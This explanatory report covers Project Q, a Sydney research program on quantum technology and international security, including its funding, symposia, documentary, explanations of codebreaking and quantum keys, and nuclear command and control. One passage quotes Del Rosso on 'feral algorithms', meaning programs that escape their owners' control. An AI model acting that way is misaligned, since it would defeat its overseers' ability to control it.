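# Project Q: James Der Derian's research program on peace and security in the quantum age

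## What Project Q was, who paid for it and whom it brought together

Project Q, in full "Peace and Security in a Quantum Age", was a research program about how quantum technology might affect war and peace. It ran from 2014 to 2024 at the University of Sydney's Centre for International Security Studies (CISS). The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation, was its main funder. James Der Derian led the program. He holds the Michael Hintze Chair of International Security at Sydney and directs CISS. He writes books and makes documentary films on war, media and technology, including the book *Virtuous War* (2009), and had earlier run projects on similar themes at Brown University.

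According to the University of Sydney's *Our projects* page, CISS wanted to find out what advances in quantum computing, quantum communications and AI would mean for societies and for relations between states. It also wanted to ask whether quantum physics should change how people think about peace and security. Both aims go back to Albert Einstein's 1946 remark that the atom had changed everything except our modes of thinking.

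### The physics in brief

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms. Physicists use it to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Before the measurement, a system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possible results. The simplest example is the qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. Physicists write its state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the squared size of a gives the chance of reading 0 and the squared size of b the chance of reading 1. The measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and leaves the qubit in the matching state, so measuring it again cannot recover a and b. A superposition differs from a coin hidden under a cup, which already shows heads or tails even though the observer doesn't know which. The values a and b can be negative and can cancel each other out, which produces effects that ignorance about a hidden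 coin never would.

Entanglement links two or more systems. If two qubits are in the joint state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, each one, measured alone, gives 0 or 1 at random, yet the two results always agree, however far apart the qubits are. A physicist in the project's documentary, whose transcript is on Docuseek's *Project Q* page, explains that in classical physics, anyone who knows everything about a whole also knows everything about its parts, while in quantum mechanics one can know everything about the pair and nothing about either member. Two sealed envelopes with copies of the same card would also agree, but when experimenters vary what they measure on each side, the correlations are stronger than any cards filled in beforehand could produce.

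Entanglement cannot carry a message, because each side sees only random results whatever the other side does. Popular accounts often blur this point. Stephen Del Rosso, the Carnegie official who championed Project Q, wrote that any action on one entangled particle affects the other, which wrongly suggests that a signal passes between them. The claim appears in *The Quantum Revolution Rolls on, and Philanthropy is Falling Behind* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2020), an essay he first published in 2018.

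Stray contact with its surroundings affects a superposition much as a measurement does. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. It makes quantum computers hard to build and is the standard reason for doubting that quantum effects survive in anything as large and warm as a brain.

### The argument for starting early

Der Derian has told the story behind the project many times, with small variations. In the World Economic Forum's *When quantum mechanics and international relations collide*, an article of March 2015, he and Benjamin Foldy named the inspiration for the first symposium: the letter in which Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard told President Roosevelt of the destructive potential of nuclear fission. E-International Relations' *James Der Derian* (2016), an interview from the third symposium, has a fuller version. Step by step, the argument runs like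 this:

1. Einstein and Szilard's warning of 1939 set off the military program that built the atomic bomb.
2. Scientists, leaders and scholars thought through the consequences only after the bomb had fallen on Japan, too late to prevent an arms race.
3. Quantum computing, communication, control and intelligence (Der Derian's "QC3I") may bring a change of similar weight, and armed forces will want them.
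4. People can set norms and rules for a technology more easily before states depend on it.
5. So the debate should begin before the machines work.

Der Derian rarely states the claim about norms and rules, but the conclusion depends on it. He comes closest in his contribution to *Quantum technologies* (Der Derian, 2024), where he quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, on President Johnson's attempt to open arms control talks in the 1960s. Oppenheimer said the attempt came twenty years too late and should have been made the day after the first nuclear test.

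The history does not fit the argument neatly. Roosevelt first responded to the letter by setting up a small advisory committee, and the full-scale program came only after British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. A more serious problem is that some people did think about the consequences in time. Speakers in Project Q's film recall that Niels Bohr first reacted to the bomb program by considering its political effects, and that he tried unsuccessfully to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the weapon before a race began. Der Derian wrote in 2024 that "a politics of fear" drowned out the scientists who pressed for disarmament after the war. If that is right, they lacked influence, and starting the conversation earlier does not provide it, so it matters a good deal who took part in Sydney.

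The letter is also an awkward model for anyone who hopes to prevent an arms race. It was an early warning about the military uses of new physics, and by Der Derian's account it led to a crash weapons program. One speaker in the film sees the same dilemma today, because the danger of quantum technology going horribly wrong probably has to count as a security matter, but treating it as one risks encouraging the most destructive kind of competition between states.

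Der Derian treats the atomic bomb as the precedent for new quantum machines, although he regularly lists transistors, lasers, LEDs and mobile phones alongside it as things the first decades of quantum physics made possible. In the 2016 interview, he said that quantum technology could well do good in medicine, economics and climate policy, but that past experience made it prudent to prepare for weapons too.

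Del Rosso had every reason to defend the nuclear comparison, but he conceded its weakest point in 2018, when he wrote that quantum technology "has no mushroom-cloud equivalent". He repeated the point in *Making the Case for Quantum International Relations* (Del Rosso, 2022). He meant this as a problem of communication. Donors and the public can picture a nuclear explosion, and they can at least imagine a thinking robot or a villainous hacker, but a quantum computer gives them nothing to picture. The difference also matters for regulation. Physicists in 1939 could already name the weapon that fission might yield and say roughly why it would be terrible. "Quantum technology" covers several tools with different uses, and one of the harms people most often expect from it, codebreaking, would be silent and might stay secret for years. Quantum technology could still do harm, but rules for it have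 no single object comparable to the warhead in nuclear arms control.

No one knew how far off the technology was, either. In February 2016 Der Derian put working quantum computers and communications five or ten years away at most. A speaker in the film says the answer has always been fifteen years, and expects to give the same answer in fifteen years' time. Only the case for insurance survives from the founding argument. It doesn't depend on a bomb, because a few meetings cost very little compared with the billions that governments and companies were putting into the machines.

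### Carnegie's grants and the three stages

The foundation lists four grants in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *University of Sydney* entry of its grants database, without amounts.

| Date | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 6 months | A conference "applying new thinking to international peace and security" |
| March 2015 | 27 months | Work on the international security implications of quantum mechanics |
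| June 2017 | Listed as 0 months | The Project Q symposium, as a renewal |
| September 2019 | 51 months | A final phase, with films, podcasts, books and articles |

The only total comes from the University of Sydney, which reported in September 2019 that Project Q had received US$1.2 million from Carnegie. The university did not break the figure down or say whether it included the final grant, dated that same month.

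CISS divides the work into three stages that roughly match the grants. In the first (2014–16), the researchers examined what quantum mechanics might mean for thinking about peace and security. In the second (2017–19), they studied the risks and benefits of particular technologies. The third (2019–2024) was for consolidating and publishing the research, and it led to two successor projects with Australian government funding. Der Derian was principal investigator throughout. His co-investigators were Jairus Grove of the University of Hawaii, Frank Smith of the US Naval War College, Alexander Wendt of Ohio State University and Colin Wight of Sydney, whom Der Derian called a sceptic in 2016.

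Sources differ on whether the project began in 2014 or 2015. CISS dates the first stage from 2014. The university's 2019 report gives an "inception in 2015" but a few lines later refers to the past six years, which would mean 2013. Most likely, the 2014 date counts from the first meeting and the 2015 date from the first research grant. Carnegie's 2014 grant paid for a single conference, and its description does not mention quantum physics. The grant of March 2015 was the first for a continuing program of quantum research. Der Derian was certainly at work by 2014, when his biography for Cyber Dialogue mentioned a new project called "War and Diplomacy in a Quantum Age". In the film he traces his interest back to a stay in Berlin in 2011 and to the phrase "quantum diplomacy", which George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, used for the idea that observing one part of a system disturbs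 the whole.

Carnegie's usual subjects in international security were nuclear weapons, great-power relations and peacebuilding, and it described its 2017 grant to Project Q as "over the horizon" philanthropic venture capital. Del Rosso reasoned that foundations can make bets that officials and academics will not, because officials are too busy with current events to think far ahead and academics are too tied to their disciplines. He describes his commitment to the project as a religious conversion on the 28-hour journey to his first Q Symposium in 2016. He granted that there were exaggerations about quantum computing, but thought the excitement helped to loosen "rusty doctrines" in the study of world politics.

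Other donors did not follow Carnegie, so the program depended on that foundation and, judging by Del Rosso's account, on his persistent advocacy within it. He appealed to other donors twice in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, in 2017 and 2018. In the second appeal he noted that a survey of the 65-member Peace and Security Funders Group had found $47 million a year going to nuclear issues and had no category for quantum. He called Carnegie's support modest, and in 2022 he admitted that nobody could conclusively determine the lasting effects of such a grant.

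### The symposia

Der Derian took as his model the 1927 Solvay Conference, which brought 29 scientists, including Einstein and Bohr, to Brussels to argue over the new quantum theory. The Sydney version ran for about two days at Q Station, a former quarantine station on Sydney Harbour, and brought together people who would not normally meet. He told E-International Relations that he chose the site because he wanted "a safe zone to share dangerous thoughts".

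According to Der Derian and Foldy's article, the first symposium, Q1, took place at CISS in February 2014. John Keane, a political theorist at Sydney, gave an interview there. Q2, held in early 2015 and titled "The Space-Time of War and Diplomacy", linked the centenaries of the First World War and the quantum revolution. Der Derian and Foldy found it ironic that scholars of international relations kept returning to the war of 1914 as the test case for their causal models, though developments in those same years led to the end of strict causality in physics. A participant writing in The Disorder of Things' *Out of Place* (2015) understood the purpose as unsettling people into thinking about space, time and security in quantum terms. That account also places the 2015 meeting at Q Station, a year before the better-known gathering there.

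Q3 ran from 11 to 13 February 2016 under the title "Peace and Security in a Quantum Age: Moment, Matter, Mind and Metaphysics". Grove lectured on the quantum nature of global terrorism, and Wendt gave a video keynote on quantum consciousness. The University of Sydney's *Probing the peace and security implications of quantum innovation* (2016) also announced the physicists Shohini Ghose from Canada and Chao-Yang Lu from the University of Science and Technology of China, the biologist Johnjoe McFadden, the historian of war Azar Gat and the artist Alexa Meade. At a round table on Wendt's book, biologists, physicists and philosophers disagreed about whether quantum effects can occur in the brain. An interviewer from E-International Relations noticed that physicists and social scientists were sometimes frustrated with each other, and Der Derian replied that he preferred "respectful dissensus"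 to agreement.

Q4, on QC3I, was not held until February 2018 and was more practical. It opened on 15 February with a public forum called "Strange Physics". Cosmos' *Forum full of future physics* gives the full title, which borrows "how I learned to stop worrying and love the bomb" from the film *Dr. Strangelove* and adds drones, AI and quantum computers to the list. The University of Sydney's *Strange physics* lists the speakers as Michael Biercuk, an experimental physicist at Sydney; Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist of nuclear weapons; Toby Walsh, an AI researcher; and Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US nuclear regulator. A 2019 meeting on "The Quantum Race" had sessions called "Sprint | Marathon | False Start?" and "Winners | Losers | Dark Horses". Not everyone accepted the word "race". In the Project Q film, one speaker compares quantum research to a fun run among universities,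 and another answers that the fun will end once somebody thinks the race can be won.

The symposia were not always annual, although Der Derian says in the film that they were, and a program on John Keane's *Quantum Thinking* page calls Q3 the "third annual" one. Q4 came two years after Q3, so there was evidently no symposium in 2017. This may be because the research grant of March 2015 ran out in mid-2017. The bushfires and then the pandemic came after 2019, and the organisers held Q6 online during Sydney's second lockdown.

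### Who came

The university counted more than 220 participants by September 2019. Scientists and scholars are easy to trace by name, as are a few artists, including Meade and the media artist Refik Anadol. In the film, Anadol presents his installation *Quantum Memories*, which draws on random quantum noise.

The evidence that soldiers and officials were involved is much thinner, and it bears directly on whether the project could succeed where Bohr had failed. Der Derian mentioned "a bunch of guys in uniforms" at Q3 and said that the Royal Australian Navy was keen on quantum. The film's narration lists naval officers and diplomats among the guests. None of these accounts includes a name or rank, or describes what the officers did with what they heard. Smith's post at the Naval War College is a firmer link to a military institution, though he took part as a researcher.

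Macfarlane is the clearest example of a former official at the symposia. She chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of American commercial reactors, from 2012 to 2014. Del Rosso had been a career diplomat but attended as the funder. The most senior officeholder in the film is Armen Sarkissian, a theoretical physicist and former president of Armenia, who argues for a "quantum politics". He is a notable advocate of the project's ideas, but his interview is not evidence that governments took part in the symposia. Named guests from the armed forces or from ministries that buy quantum technology would have been stronger evidence of influence.

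### The film

*Project Q: War, Peace, and Quantum Mechanics* is an 89-minute documentary that Der Derian directed, wrote, produced and narrated. He says in the film that Einstein and Szilard wrote a letter, Bohr and John Wheeler wrote an article, and "we decided to make a film". The purpose was to give people outside physics some fluency in the subject, and the distributor offers it to schools and colleges as well as the public. Der Derian travels from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen to laboratories in Silicon Valley and Shanghai, with footage from the symposia in between. Wendt introduces himself as a walking wave function, and a comic sketch replaces Schrödinger's cat with a dog.

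It is uneven as a physics lesson. The explanation of entanglement is excellent, but the narration wrongly claims that experiments in the 1960s and 1970s proved the Copenhagen interpretation, the view of Bohr's circle that a system has no definite properties until someone measures it. The experiments were evidence against theories in which particles carry preset measurement results and nothing passes between them faster than light. Other interpretations of quantum mechanics, including the one with many parallel worlds, predict the same outcomes.

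The film came out later than planned. The University of Sydney's *international relations goes quantum* (December 2020) gave 2021 as the release date for both the film and a book of essays. The film screened at the Melbourne Documentary Film Festival on 20 July 2024, and its Sydney premiere was set for 29 October 2025 at the university's Footbridge Theatre. The Australian Institute of Physics' *Project Q* notice lists that free screening as part of the United Nations' International Year of Quantum Science and Technology. CISS was the host, and Stan Grant, a journalist and visiting fellow there, was to moderate the discussion with Der Derian.

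The distributor's promotional page carries fifteen endorsements of the film and no criticism. The physicist Donald Spector praises the film for raising awareness of quantum technology. Paul Davies, also a physicist, describes it as a survey of the quantum world and its potential to upset basic assumptions, and Rodrigo Araiza Bravo, a co-founder of the Quantum Ethics Project, hopes it will start a debate. Several other endorsers have ties to the project or its director. Mark Salter of the University of Ottawa edited *Security Dialogue* when it published Project Q's special issue in 2020. Ted Bogosian, who calls the film "the most consequential documentary anywhere", teaches at Brown, where Der Derian used to work.

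## Quantum computing, communication and sensing as security problems

Der Derian based the label QC3I on C3I, a Cold War military term for command, control, communications and intelligence. His version replaces command with quantum computing. In the 2016 interview with E-International Relations, he named the parts without defining them and tied only two to a definite advantage. Whoever has the machines could decrypt messages protected by RSA, the best-known form of public-key encryption, and secure their own with quantum keys. He gave "control" no technology of its own. Quantum sensing, the use of quantum states for very precise measurement, fits best under intelligence, though it also matters for navigation.

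### Codebreaking

In RSA, the owner of a key publishes a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the primes. It is hard to recover the primes from N, even though multiplying them is easy. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, ordinary computers might need billions of years to solve the problems behind today's standard encryption.

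The mathematician Peter Shor found a way round this in 1994. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7. Divide its successive powers by 15 and note the remainders: 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on.
2. The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4, and 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1.
3. It follows that 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
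4. But 15 divides neither 48 nor 50, so each must contain one of its prime factors. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

Some starting numbers fail, so one tries another. An ordinary computer can do every step except finding the period quickly, even when N has hundreds of digits. The period may be astronomically long.

Only that step needs a quantum computer. For 15, four qubits can hold a superposition of the exponents 0 to 15, and the machine computes the remainder for all of them together. Measuring now would give one random exponent and its remainder, which is useless. So the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions of the different exponents cancel out except at results that fit the period. The possible readings are then 0, 4, 8 and 12, all equally likely. Divided by 16, the readings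 4 and 12 give 1/4 and 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A reading of 8 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and a reading of 0 gives no information, so half the runs succeed. Popular accounts in which a quantum computer "tries every answer at once" leave out the cancellation, without which the method would be no better than guessing.

Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic curve cryptography (ECC), the other widely used public-key system. It does not break the ciphers that encrypt messages once two parties share a key. The best known quantum attack on those ciphers is far weaker, and longer keys are enough to defend against it. So Der Derian and his colleague Stuart Rollo overstated the threat in their 2024 article when they wrote that quantum computers might eventually hack classically encrypted messages "in seconds".

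*Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025), a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an attacker records encrypted traffic today and stores it until a quantum computer can read it. Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years and the ministry takes ten years to replace its encryption. Any codebreaking machine built within the next 35 years will then expose some of them. This is a better argument for starting early than the comparison with the atomic bomb, because no later agreement can make a stolen cable secret again. The remedy, however, is a change of software, which engineers can make without any new thinking about world politics.

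### Quantum keys and their limits

Quantum key distribution serves only to give two parties the same secret key. In the standard version, the sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon with a setting also chosen at random. The two then compare settings over an ordinary line, without revealing the bits, and keep the bits for which the settings matched. An eavesdropper who intercepts the photons has to guess the settings. She guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess gives the receiver a wrong bit half the time, so she spoils about a quarter of the bits they keep. The two can detect these errors by comparing a sample of the bits, and then throw the key away.

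With quantum key distribution, the encrypted message still travels over an ordinary channel. The method does not protect the computers at either end or confirm who is using them, so the parties also need an earlier shared secret or a digital signature. An adversary can still stop communication by cutting the line. Because optical fibre absorbs photons, long fibre networks pass keys through relay stations, and whoever controls a relay can read the keys.

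Der Derian and Rollo nevertheless wrote that such systems can provide "completely secure, unhackable lines of communication", and pointed to a Chinese prototype network stretching nearly 5,000 kilometres. Michael Biercuk, the Sydney physicist who spoke at Q4, had objected to the word "unhackable" four years earlier. In *Read Before Pontificating on Quantum Technology*, Biercuk (2020) explained that "provably secure" is a technical term about the probability of eavesdropping in a round of communication that appears to have succeeded. Journalists and analysts had turned it into "unhackable", although a research subfield studies attacks on quantum communication systems.

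Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers. It replaces factoring with other mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers know of no fast quantum method for solving these problems, but nobody has proved that none exists. The main attraction of quantum key distribution is that its security doesn't depend on assuming that a mathematical problem is hard to solve.

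For most users, post-quantum cryptography is still a better choice than quantum key distribution. Freymann, Orbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantum Revolution*, a guide for allied policymakers, call post-quantum cryptography the practical hedge against harvesting and describe quantum key distribution as expensive, limited in range and dependent on vulnerable classical equipment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists goes further, arguing that detecting an eavesdropper brings no significant advantage because someone who copies a classically encrypted message can't read it anyway. That is true only while the classical encryption holds, and harvesters store messages to read once it fails. But post-quantum cryptography addresses the same threat far more cheaply, and organisations can already install it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for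 candidate methods in 2016 and published three in 2024.

### Sensors, navigation and submarines

Satellite navigation relies on faint radio signals that an enemy can jam and that don't penetrate seawater. The usual backup is inertial navigation, in which the vehicle measures its own acceleration and calculates how far it has moved. Small errors build up quickly. A constant error of one ten-thousandth of gravity puts the estimated position out by about 180 metres after ten minutes.

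A quantum accelerometer uses a cloud of very cold atoms. Laser pulses put each atom into a superposition of two paths and then bring the paths back together. Acceleration shifts the interference pattern by an amount proportional to the acceleration and to the square of the time between pulses. Since atoms of one kind are identical and the laser's wavelength is accurately known, the instrument should drift much less than a mechanical one. Another way to navigate is to measure small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field or gravity and match them to a map, though the map's quality limits how well this works.

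Submarine detection is a more speculative use. Der Derian and Rollo noted that sensitive magnetic and gravitational instruments can detect metal and large objects underwater, and warned of serious consequences for Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines. They gave no detection range. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect the hull only ten times as far away, even without magnetic noise from waves, rocks and the aircraft carrying the sensor. Gravity sensing is less promising still, because a submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces and so leaves very little extra mass to detect. Better sensors might help a navy search a narrow strait, but they will not by themselves allow it to find submarines throughout the oceans.

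Biercuk had a similar complaint about quantum radar, which Chinese media presented as a threat to stealth aircraft. The public research he reviewed showed roughly a twofold improvement in imaging in a laboratory at one metre.

### The 2016 forecast after ten years

Der Derian predicted that quantum computing and communication would become operational in "5 or 10 [years] at the maximum", a period that ended in February 2026. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by operational, which he didn't specify.

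He was right about communication almost at once. China launched a quantum satellite in 2016 and announced a quantum network in the city of Jinan the next year, according to *The Leap Into Quantum Technology* (2017), the Center for a New American Security's online excerpt from a primer that Biercuk and Richard Fontaine wrote for the online magazine War on the Rocks. It is harder to judge whether he was right about sensors, because atomic clocks are quantum sensors and every GPS satellite carries them. The newer navigation instruments have reached field trials. In August 2025 the US Space Force launched its X-37B spaceplane with a quantum inertial sensor aboard as a test. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How quantum technology for defence can be developed ethically*, defence departments around the world are adopting quantum technology for uses including detection and navigation.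 But Giordano (2026), in *Quantum Technologies, Part Two*, an assessment from the US National Defense University, still calls the field nascent and advises against both laxity and exaggerated alarm.

Quantum computers exist too, and companies were renting out time on them by 2020. They cannot yet break RSA encryption, the capability Der Derian singled out in 2016. Google's leading processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits. The largest array of neutral-atom qubits has 6,100, but its builders had not used it for computation when Physics World reported on it in 2026.

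What has changed is the size of the machine that codebreakers would need. The common estimate for RSA-2048, the usual version with a 2,048-bit N, was once 20 million physical qubits. The Google researcher Craig Gidney brought it below one million in 2025, and by February 2026 another estimate had reached 100,000. Soon afterwards the start-up Oratomic and Google's quantum group published new figures on the same day:

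| Design | Code to break | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratomic, smallest machine | ECC-256 | 10,000 | 3 years |
| Oratomic, smallest machine | RSA-2048 | 10,000 | 120 years |
| Oratomic, faster machine | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Oratomic, faster machine | RSA-2048 | 100,000 | 97 days |
| Google | ECC-256 | 500,000 | 18 minutes |

Much of the saving comes from more efficient error correction. Physical qubits are so error-prone that designers spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many of them. Google's method needs hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. Oratomic's typically needs about ten, but it requires links between distant qubits, which neutral atoms can provide more easily than Google's superconducting circuits.

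QuTech's *Expert commentary* (2026), from a Dutch quantum research institute, advised readers to look past the figure of 10,000. The table supports that advice, since 120 years is too long to wait for one key. The old design needed 20 million qubits for eight hours, or about 18,000 qubit-years (qubits multiplied by running time). Oratomic's 97-day design needs about 27,000. For RSA, then, the designers have mostly exchanged a huge, fast machine for a smaller, slower one. That is still progress, because size is the hardest thing for engineers to achieve. But the physicist Maria Violaris told Physics World that Oratomic's faster design relies on more speculative assumptions, while the smallest one mostly combines things that laboratories have shown to work separately.

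Intelligent CIO Middle East, a trade magazine, estimated that Gidney's result brought the breaking of RSA about seven years closer, assuming that qubit counts double every eighteen months. Google's researchers warn against assuming such steady growth, because progress depends on overcoming particular barriers to larger machines. Google has nevertheless set itself a 2029 deadline for moving its major systems to post-quantum cryptography.

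Der Derian's forecast was therefore wrong about the use that mattered most to his argument, though by less than a sceptic in 2016 might have expected. Biercuk's opposite forecast was also partly wrong. In 2020 he called codebreaking a "multi-decadal play" that would probably need a gigantic machine, and he saw no obvious fundamental change in the pace of development. The University of Sydney's *Carnegie Corp awards funding for quantum project* (2019), which announced the last US$400,000 for Project Q, had quoted the project's view that innovation was accelerating "exponentially". Biercuk described the hardware of the time more accurately, but neither forecast accounted for the extent to which better designs would shrink the machine required. In April 2026 his own company, Q-CTRL, published a proposal for reducing the requirements further.

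### Frank Smith's objection: hype

Frank Smith, one of the project's co-investigators, studied the forecasts themselves. In *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, his chapter in the book that Der Derian and Wendt edited, Smith (2022) distinguishes a rational view of hype from a performative one. On the rational view, hype is exaggeration, and better information should correct it. Smith prefers the performative view, in which talk about a technology's future has effects whether or not the predictions come true. In the Cato Institute's outline of a talk with the same title, he describes hype as raising "exceptional expectations", which can shape military research and how states perceive threats.

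He compares this with two older ideas in security studies. Threat inflation means making a danger look worse than it is, so a critic who alleges it needs some estimate of the real danger. Hype can be about promise as well as danger, and it may turn out to be accurate. In securitization, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and, if the audience agrees, wins support for exceptional measures. Researchers at Queen's University have used that idea to suggest that a government might escape criticism of its quantum spending by calling the technology necessary to protect the state. Smith's theory covers the more ordinary case of a laboratory that promises better sensors, makes no claim about survival, and may ask only for a larger budget.

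The theory is that hype is common in national security, that its content is familiar, that audiences accept it to varying degrees and that it has significant consequences. Smith found ample hype about quantum computers, communications and sensors in his case study. National security professionals' acceptance of it varied with their familiarity with the subject, and consequential decisions "appear to follow". This last finding is the weakest, because governments also had ordinary reasons to fund quantum research and a single case can hardly show what they would have spent without the hype. Smith presents the study as a proof of concept.

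Another difficulty is that if hype can be accurate, a minister who recognizes it still doesn't know whether to believe it. To judge that, the minister needs someone like Biercuk, who advised security writers to learn the basics, consult people who have built the hardware, trace claims to their primary sources and ask what the person making them stands to gain. The last test applies to him too, since Q-CTRL sells quantum technology and his article recommends its training products. His warnings about codebreaking and "unhackable" networks are still credible, because someone in his business would gain more from excitement than from caution.

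Smith's argument applies to the project's own rationale. He advises caution about citing quantum technologies to support quantum approaches to international relations, because expectations rise and fall in cycles. Del Rosso, who valued the excitement for loosening old doctrines, replied to such doubts that the billions invested by companies and governments had helped to "validate the exuberance" of people outside physics. This part of his reply is circular if Smith is right, because investment that hype helped to attract isn't independent evidence that the hype is justified.

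His claim that excitement can start useful conversations has better support. *Assessing the journey of technology hype in the field of quantum technology* found that expectations helped researchers to secure funding and later led to discussions about ethics and about whether the promised results would arrive. Project Q is a fair example of that. Smith's worry that hype draws attention away from less flashy changes also fits the project. Der Derian and Rollo discussed unhackable networks and quantum-guided weapons but never mentioned post-quantum cryptography, the one defence against codebreaking that governments could already adopt.

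### From early warning to quantum accords

Their 2024 article mainly called for discussion of the risks before quantum technology matures, and proposed no treaty, export rule or inspection scheme. They expected a division between quantum "haves" and "have-nots", and thought someone would eventually turn the technology into weapons. They also feared accidents, citing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima as examples of how complex technologies can cause harm that no one intended. They imagined a local fault in a quantum system spreading into a global crisis.

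A successor project, Quantum Meta-Ethics, was supposed to produce something more concrete. According to the University of Sydney's *Quantum ethics project awarded DFAT grant* (2021), Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade gave CISS A$800,000 over two years to develop "world-first quantum accords" on the ethical use of quantum technologies. The money came from a partnership between Australia and India on cyber and critical technology. Der Derian led the work with Rajeswari Rajagopalan of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi. He ruled out a formal set of universal rules, arguing that no single ethical framework could suit every actor, technology and stage of development. Instead, the project would seek consensus on good practice among governments, companies, military representatives and scholars.

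That was a sensible way to get people from different countries to take part. It also left open what an accord would require and who would detect violations.

A second successor, Critical Quantum Technology, has the same two institutional partners and the same Australian ministry behind it. The University of Sydney lists its outputs as a digital book, an online short course, a documentary and a government discussion paper with policy recommendations and "an accords framework". The accords had thus become part of a discussion paper. As of December 2026, the university's project page does not give the framework's text or provisions, and it names no government that has endorsed the framework. There is no sign that accords have been published elsewhere or that any government has taken them up. The discussion paper may have reached officials privately, but without a public text outsiders cannot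 judge what the accords contain or whether they influenced policy.

Other organisations are also working on the governance of quantum technology. In April 2025, according to the Indian School of Business' *AICCTP* notice, the Australia–India partnership began funding a separate project on principles for responsible quantum technology in the Indo-Pacific. The project's partners are the school, Australia's national science agency and an Indian industry council. On 28 May 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies. CIGI's *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, calls it the first intergovernmental standard for developing and using these technologies responsibly. The commentary considers its principles of democratic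 values, secure access to technology, collaboration and accountability sound but familiar. OECD recommendations are not legally binding on members.

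## Artificial intelligence and the control of nuclear weapons

Project Q named AI among its subjects from early on but produced little about it that is publicly available. The evidence of this work is mainly a remark in an interview, a line in several statements of aims, a public forum and one substantial paper, on nuclear command.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In the Cold War term C3I, intelligence means information about an enemy. Der Derian seems to have kept that sense when he explained QC3I to E-International Relations in February 2016, because he brought up AI separately, at the end of the same answer. He said people had to start to understand "the idea of quantum artificial intelligence", but he didn't explain what it was. The program for that month's symposium, reproduced on John Keane's website, also lists AI among the technologies whose political, ethical and philosophical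 implications the guests would consider.

The University of Sydney later took the letter I to mean artificial intelligence. Its project page lists the subjects of the second stage (2017–19) as "computing, communication, control and artificial intelligence", and a University of Sydney article from December 2020 has almost the same list. Yet the title of Q4, held in the middle of that stage, has "Intelligence" without "artificial". The meaning affects what the project covers, because military intelligence includes sensing and codebreaking, which rest on well-understood physics, while nobody had yet built "quantum artificial intelligence" in a useful form.

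The forum that opened Q4 in February 2018 was the project's most public discussion of AI. In its notice for the forum, the University of Sydney predicted that AI, autonomous systems and quantum computing would converge and change the world even more profoundly than physics had in the twentieth century. One of the speakers, Toby Walsh, led a research group on algorithmic decision theory and was well placed to say whether AI needed quantum computers. However, there appears to be no public recording or written account of what he and the other speakers said. The project did keep an open library of recorded lectures and panels, according to the University of Sydney's *Carnegie Corporation awards funding to quantum project* (2019).

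In a 2018 essay that the Carnegie Corporation of New York republished, Del Rosso wrote that Project Q had asked whether the quantum revolution would lead to "sentient computer programs, feral algorithms, and nonhuman forms of intelligence". Neither his essay nor the university's descriptions of the project give an answer. He didn't define a feral algorithm, which is presumably a program that has escaped its owners' control. An ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory. Running a program on a quantum computer might make it much faster, but is no reason to expect it to become sentient unless consciousness depends on quantum physics, as Wendt believes.

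Del Rosso also described AI as increasingly linked to quantum issues and even reliant on them. This is true of the chips AI runs on, since every transistor depends on quantum physics, but AI systems did not need quantum computers in 2018 and still don't in 2026.

### Peter Hayes on nuclear command

*Nuclear Command-and-Control in the Quantum Era* (Hayes, 2018) goes into much more detail. It applies the vaguest term in QC3I to a specific subject, nuclear command and control. Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, and is an honorary professor at CISS, wrote the paper for a Q4 panel on "quantum control" with funding from the MacArthur Foundation.

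A state that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons always to be ready for almost instant use when a legitimate leader orders it, and never to be used without such an order. Hayes calls this the "always-never" dilemma. A coded lock on a warhead will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one if an attack destroys the capital before anyone can send the code. If the government hands out the codes in advance, a rogue officer could use them.

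States manage the dilemma through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, machines and links that connect leaders to their weapons. The American system began after the Second World War with bombers and radios. It now has nearly separate networks for land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, some of which still used eight-inch floppy disks when Hayes wrote. He thought the system could probably send an attack order under almost any circumstances, but might not survive long enough to control or end a nuclear war. The military had also merged many of its nuclear and conventional communications, which creates another tension because conventional commanders want to delegate decisions to individual units, while nuclear commanders want to centralize them.

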